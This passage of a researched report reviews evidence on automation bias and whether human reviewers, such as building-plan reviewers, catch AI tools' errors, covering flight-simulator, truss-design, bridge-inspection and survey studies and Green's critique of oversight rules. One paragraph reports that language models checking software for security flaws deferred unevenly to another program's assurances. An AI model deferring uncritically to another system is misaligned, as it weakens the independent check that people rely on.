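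Each participant faced 100 events. The averages are from Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA. The 6.0 in the third row is the total minus the other figures.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no alert | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave the wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
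| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Participants with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while participants without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

Over all 100 events in the 1999 paper, people with the aid did better than people without it. The abstract states that people without the aid did better, but that is true only of the twelve events where the aid failed. People with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on those twelve. The aid therefore did more harm than good only if a mistake on one of the twelve was at least 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on an ordinary event.

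On average, participants thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith in the aid does not explain their errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

The participants were students earning course credit, and they had only ten seconds to notice a gauge in the red while also operating a joystick, whereas a plan reviewer can spend an hour on a drawing. But the students' check was unusually easy, since they only had to glance at a gauge they knew to be right. A reviewer who doubts a tool's reading of a fire wall has to work out the answer herself.

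### Why experience and training do not remove the effect

Eleven years later, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They also concluded that practice alone does not overcome complacency, the tendency to watch a machine less closely than its reliability warrants.

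One explanation for why people miss a machine's errors is how they divide their attention. People with several things to do attend to whatever seems to need it, and a tool that has been right for weeks seems to need little checking. Every day without a visible failure strengthens the habit of not checking. Experience may not help, because experienced users have had more of those days. Some people even look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows.

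Plan reviewers usually work on one file at a time with no second task, but that may not protect them from automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, notes that researchers have also found this bias in people with only one task, possibly because the machine's output was complicated to verify. Some studies found that people under time pressure depended more on the machine, and others found that they depended on it less.

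Training can still reduce one kind of error, which is following a machine's wrong instructions. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and another that they must. She told a third group about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. The third group followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 in the first group. Telling people that they must check made no reliable difference.

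None of the training reduced errors of omission, in which the machine doesn't report a problem and people miss it because the screen shows them nothing to question. The EU AI Act's requirement to make operators aware of automation bias may therefore help them catch false alarms more than problems the machine misses.

Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests remedies, such as training and new procedures, that do not address all the causes. For instance, a reviewer who knows that her tool flags most narrow stairs can reasonably think an unflagged stair is more likely to be wide enough. She may then miss a narrow one without being lazy.

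### Designers and AI advice on trusses

The experiments closest to structural engineering concern trusses, the frames of straight bars that hold up many roofs and bridges. Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022), in *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed data from 100 mechanical engineering students at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California at Berkeley. In each of 30 problems, a student chose a change meant to give the truss more strength for its weight, then saw an AI's suggestion and could accept it or do something else. For the first 20 problems, the AI was right 80% of the time for half the students and 20% of the time for the rest, and the two rates were swapped for the last 10.

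The students were not very good at the task. Before seeing the AI's suggestions, they averaged the equivalent of between six and seven good choices out of 20. A student who always accepted the better AI's suggestions would have done more than twice as well, while one who always accepted the worse AI's would have done worse than alone.

More capable students got better final scores when working with the poor AI, with a correlation of 0.33, but ability did not predict how often students accepted either AI's suggestions. The more capable students may have done better because they chose the right suggestions to refuse. Less confident students accepted more of the poor AI's suggestions. Chong and colleagues report correlations, not the share of wrong suggestions that students accepted, so their results cannot be compared directly with the 65% in the flight simulator.

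Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* reports that students lost confidence in the AI when it did badly but did not gain confidence when it did well. They also lost confidence in themselves when the AI's accuracy changed, whether it improved or got worse. *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, also from Carnegie Mellon, describes a vicious cycle in which people blame themselves for the AI's poor performance and keep following its bad advice. A graduate engineer could easily fall into this cycle if she assumes that a strange result must come from a load she entered wrongly.

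In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, Zhang, Raina and colleagues gave teams a design problem and changed it abruptly partway through. AI helped the weaker teams at first but hurt the stronger ones both before and after the change. The AI dates from 2021 or earlier, and a better one might have helped the stronger teams too.

### Engineering students and bridge inspectors

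Solnosky (2026), in *Student Successes and Struggles when Adopting Text-based AI Activities*, studied two classes at Pennsylvania State University that used chatbots for steel design. One had 38 future structural engineers, and the other had 60 students from related fields such as construction and mechanical systems. On a problem about stress in a beam's cross-section, the recorded rate of blind copying in the second class was 39%.

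Solnosky traced none of the mistakes in the structural analysis assignment to AI. No student relied on the AI alone when it disagreed with their own calculation. The students did worse on an open-ended design task, where they had to list the advantages and disadvantages of their ideas. Some accepted points from the AI that were illogical or had nothing to do with the building.

The difference makes sense, because a student can check a calculated stress against her own figure but has no such figure for a plausible disadvantage. However, the lack of AI mistakes in the calculations is weak evidence that students checked the AI's answers. If an answer was right, a student who copied it and one who verified it would have handed in the same number. The classes also had no control group without AI, and teachers had already warned the students about false answers.

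In *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, Dalilian and Nembhard (2024) compared simulated drone inspections of bridges done with the help of an 80% accurate AI to inspections done without AI. They tracked participants' gaze and found that vigilance and gaze patterns influenced performance. In a related thesis, *Empirical investigation of biometric and behavioral indicators of human performance*, Dalilian trained software to use brain signals, eye movements and drone controls to predict when an inspector would miss a crack.

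Eye tracking could give an authority better evidence than the time of a click, since it could show that a reviewer never looked at the staircase before approving it. But it would be an intrusive way to supervise staff, and it could not prove that a reviewer who looked at the staircase had thought about its width.

### What carries over to plan reviewers

As of early December 2026, no published controlled experiment appears to have tested whether plan reviewers, planning officers or building officials catch an AI tool's errors. Seattle's trial of CivCheck compared the tool's results with work that reviewers had already finished, so it did not test how seeing those results would have affected the reviewers. Estimates have to come from other fields, and they differ from field to field.

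The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from AI if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The finding about effort suggests that a council may leave more errors uncorrected if it makes a draft easier to accept than to reject. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that healthcare experts often struggled to recognise and recover from an AI's mistakes.

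Other evidence suggests that professionals do better than these results imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on work like their own, and the few studies that found bias under those conditions found much less of it. Many of the other studies used paid online workers, who had no stake in the answer and a reason to finish quickly.

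*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on an easy case, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. This might reflect the academy's training or the kind of people it admits. Beliefs about AI and experience with it made no clear difference, which conflicts with the result about attitudes in the larger experiment.

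The two kinds of error and the effect of extra effort probably carry over to plan review, but the error rates probably don't. A plan reviewer with a reasonable caseload resembles the experts in the more encouraging studies. One who has to clear forty drafts in a morning has much the same incentives as an online worker paid by the task, whatever her qualifications.

A future study would also need a good measure of automation bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured it by how often participants agreed with the AI, which is as ambiguous as the rate at which officers accept drafts. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a stricter measure, which counts the cases where a person judges correctly at first and then changes to the machine's wrong answer. A council could count these cases if its officers recorded a provisional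 view before seeing the draft.

### What engineers say about their own checking

Surveys are more reassuring than experiments, but they record what people say they do. In Omni Calculator's *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026), 89% of engineers said they verify every AI result, 6% trusted the results without hesitation and 5% did not trust them at all.

"Verify" could mean anything from an independent calculation to reading the answer twice. In the same survey, 52% said they still do rough hand calculations to catch wrong answers. The others may have other good checks, such as a second program, or they may only look at whether the number seems sensible. An overworked engineer may also sincerely believe that she checks everything when she does not.

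Solnosky's students expressed distrust of AI more often than trust, and mostly agreed that they could notice and resist its influence. Yet he concluded that both classes trusted AI's results more than a professional engineer should. These findings do not directly contradict each other, because only 19 of the 60 students in the second class answered the survey, and the students who copied answers may not have been the ones who claimed to be careful.

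### Why rare errors are harder to catch

According to slides from a lecture hosted by NASA, automating more of a system generally brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. A similar trade-off can arise when a tool becomes more accurate, even if the reviewer stays just as careful.

In this invented example, a reviewer checks 1,000 results from a tool. She notices 70% of its errors and wrongly doubts 2% of its correct results.

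| | Tool wrong in 1 case in 10 | Tool wrong in 1 case in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the tool | 100 | 1 |
| Errors she notices | 70 | 0.7 |
| Correct results she wrongly doubts | 18 | 20 |
| Share of her doubts that are justified | 80% | 3% |

She is usually right when she disagrees with the first tool, but when she disagrees with the second, she is wrong about 29 times out of 30. She will learn from this to defer to the tool, which is sensible most of the time, but she may then also defer when she has found a real error.

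In practice, she would probably become less careful. At five cases a day, she would meet an error every second day with the first tool and about once every 200 working days with the second. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

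The more accurate tool is still much safer overall. Even if the reviewer missed its only error, one error would get through, compared with 30 from the other tool. The less accurate tool would be the better choice only if the more accurate tool's rare errors were more than 30 times as harmful on average. That could happen if the less accurate tool mostly misread room names and the more accurate one occasionally left out a column.

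Human review also starts to take a lot of time for each error it prevents. If each check takes 15 minutes, the reviewer spends 250 hours on the 1,000 cases, which is under four hours for each error she notices with the first tool and about 357 hours with the second. A city might do better to spend most of those hours inspecting buildings or examining a few designs in depth.

### Rejecting correct advice

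People can also rely on a machine too little. Researchers call reluctance to use a machine's advice *algorithm aversion*. False alarms are a common cause, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026).

In the truss experiment, the students chose well about a third of the time, while the better AI was right 80% of the time. A student who accepted a random half of its suggestions and otherwise kept her own choice would have been right about 56% of the time. A policy that encouraged her to disagree more often would probably have made her trusses worse.

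Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains.

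The researcher Sinan Aral gives a similar account in Fast Company Middle East. He says that people with AI did better than people alone in about 85% of the studies his team has seen, but that AI alone usually did better still. He does not think this means employers should replace their staff. In his own experiment, roughly 2,000 teams made advertisements, and the teams that included AI produced 50% more per worker.

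These results weaken the argument that a human should decide for the sake of accuracy, and better AI will probably weaken it further. An officer who overrules a very accurate AI reading of a stair's width will usually be wrong. But experiments like these score people against an agreed right answer, so they cannot test decisions that lack one, such as how much daylight a neighbour should lose to an extension.

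### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. His argument has three steps:

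1. These policies assume that people can catch and correct an algorithm's errors.
2. The evidence shows that people generally cannot do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore create a false sense of security. They legitimise flawed systems, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

A housing ministry could answer every question about a planning tool's accuracy by pointing out that an officer makes the decision. If she approved a bad building extension, she would take the blame, although the ministry chose the tool and someone else set her workload.

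Green wants institutions to do more of the oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency would need approval before going ahead.

The second step is open to challenge. Even in the flight simulator, participants noticed 59% of the events that the aid failed to announce, and professionals doing their own work may do better. The experiments also mostly test isolated mistakes, whereas people are likely to notice large failures. If a software update made a tool recommend refusing every extension in Barnet, an officer would probably realise within a day. But nobody has measured how many errors a planning officer catches, which supports Green's demand for evidence.

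Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors, such as giving an applicant somebody who can answer for the decision. But if those are the real reasons for oversight, a government should not present the officer's signature as a safety check.

Green's alternative of institutional oversight could also fail. An agency might write a thorough justification that nobody reads, and public approval of a tool does not help an applicant whose drawings it later misreads. The two forms of oversight work best together. SolarAPP+ comes fairly close to the institutional kind, because officials helped set its limits in advance and researchers have published inspection results.

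### Recording one's own view first

According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. It makes them do some of the thinking and gives them their own answer to compare with the AI's.

The benefit of making an estimate before seeing the AI's may fade. *The Confidence Equation*, a paper in the *Journal of Management Studies*, describes six studies in which people estimated corporate credit ratings this way. Over three sessions, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's suggestions, and their overall accuracy improved.

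That is a good result if the tool is right. But if PlanAssist consistently misread a policy on side extensions, an officer who had seen 200 of its drafts might have learned the same misreading, and her supposedly independent view would then confirm the mistake. A council could guard against this by occasionally giving the same application to an officer who does not use the tool.

### Planting errors

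In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained people to use a diagnostic aid. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that it could make mistakes. Those who had seen it fail checked its later advice more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate complacency.

Planted errors could also make real ones seem less rare. If a supervisor planted 20 errors among every 1,000 results from the more accurate tool, the reviewer would encounter an error about every two weeks instead of once in 200 working days. The city would also learn what share of the planted errors she catches. If she found 12 of the 20, it would know that her sign-off on the other results was a limited safeguard.

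Somebody would have to make sure that no planted error ended up in a real permit. The test would also cover only mistakes the supervisor had thought of, so a reviewer who finds every narrowed staircase may still miss an unsupported load.

### Adding a second person

Skitka's second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. One possible reason is that people try less hard when they share responsibility for a task.

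This was a weak form of second review, because both people watched the same screen with the same aid, and the co-pilot also had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve. A second plan reviewer who works separately and does not know the first one's conclusion might do much better. If each reviewer independently missed 30% of errors, both would miss only 9%, but the combined miss rate would stay close to 30% if the second reviewer only glanced at the first one's approval.

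The second reviewer could be another AI, but it might have the same weakness. *Trusting the Tool* tested whether language models that look for security flaws in software rely too heavily on another program's assurances. The paper reports that the models deferred unevenly to the program's evidence. Giving the second AI only the original drawings would therefore be safer.

### Showing the evidence

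Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect in Skitka's experiment. The added word did not make checking any easier.

*Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations sometimes increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. For example, a reviewer can check a stair's width in seconds if a link opens the drawing at the stair with the measured line highlighted. But to check a paragraph on why an extension suits its street, she would have to assess the street herself.

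*Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* proposes a tool that only marks possible cracks on the concrete decks of Japanese bridges. The marks make false alarms easy to dismiss, but inspectors still have to examine the bridge closely to find any cracks the tool missed.

A tool can also withhold its answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. Withholding answers reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more of the conditions they were looking for. They may have taken the lack of an answer as a sign that nothing was wrong.
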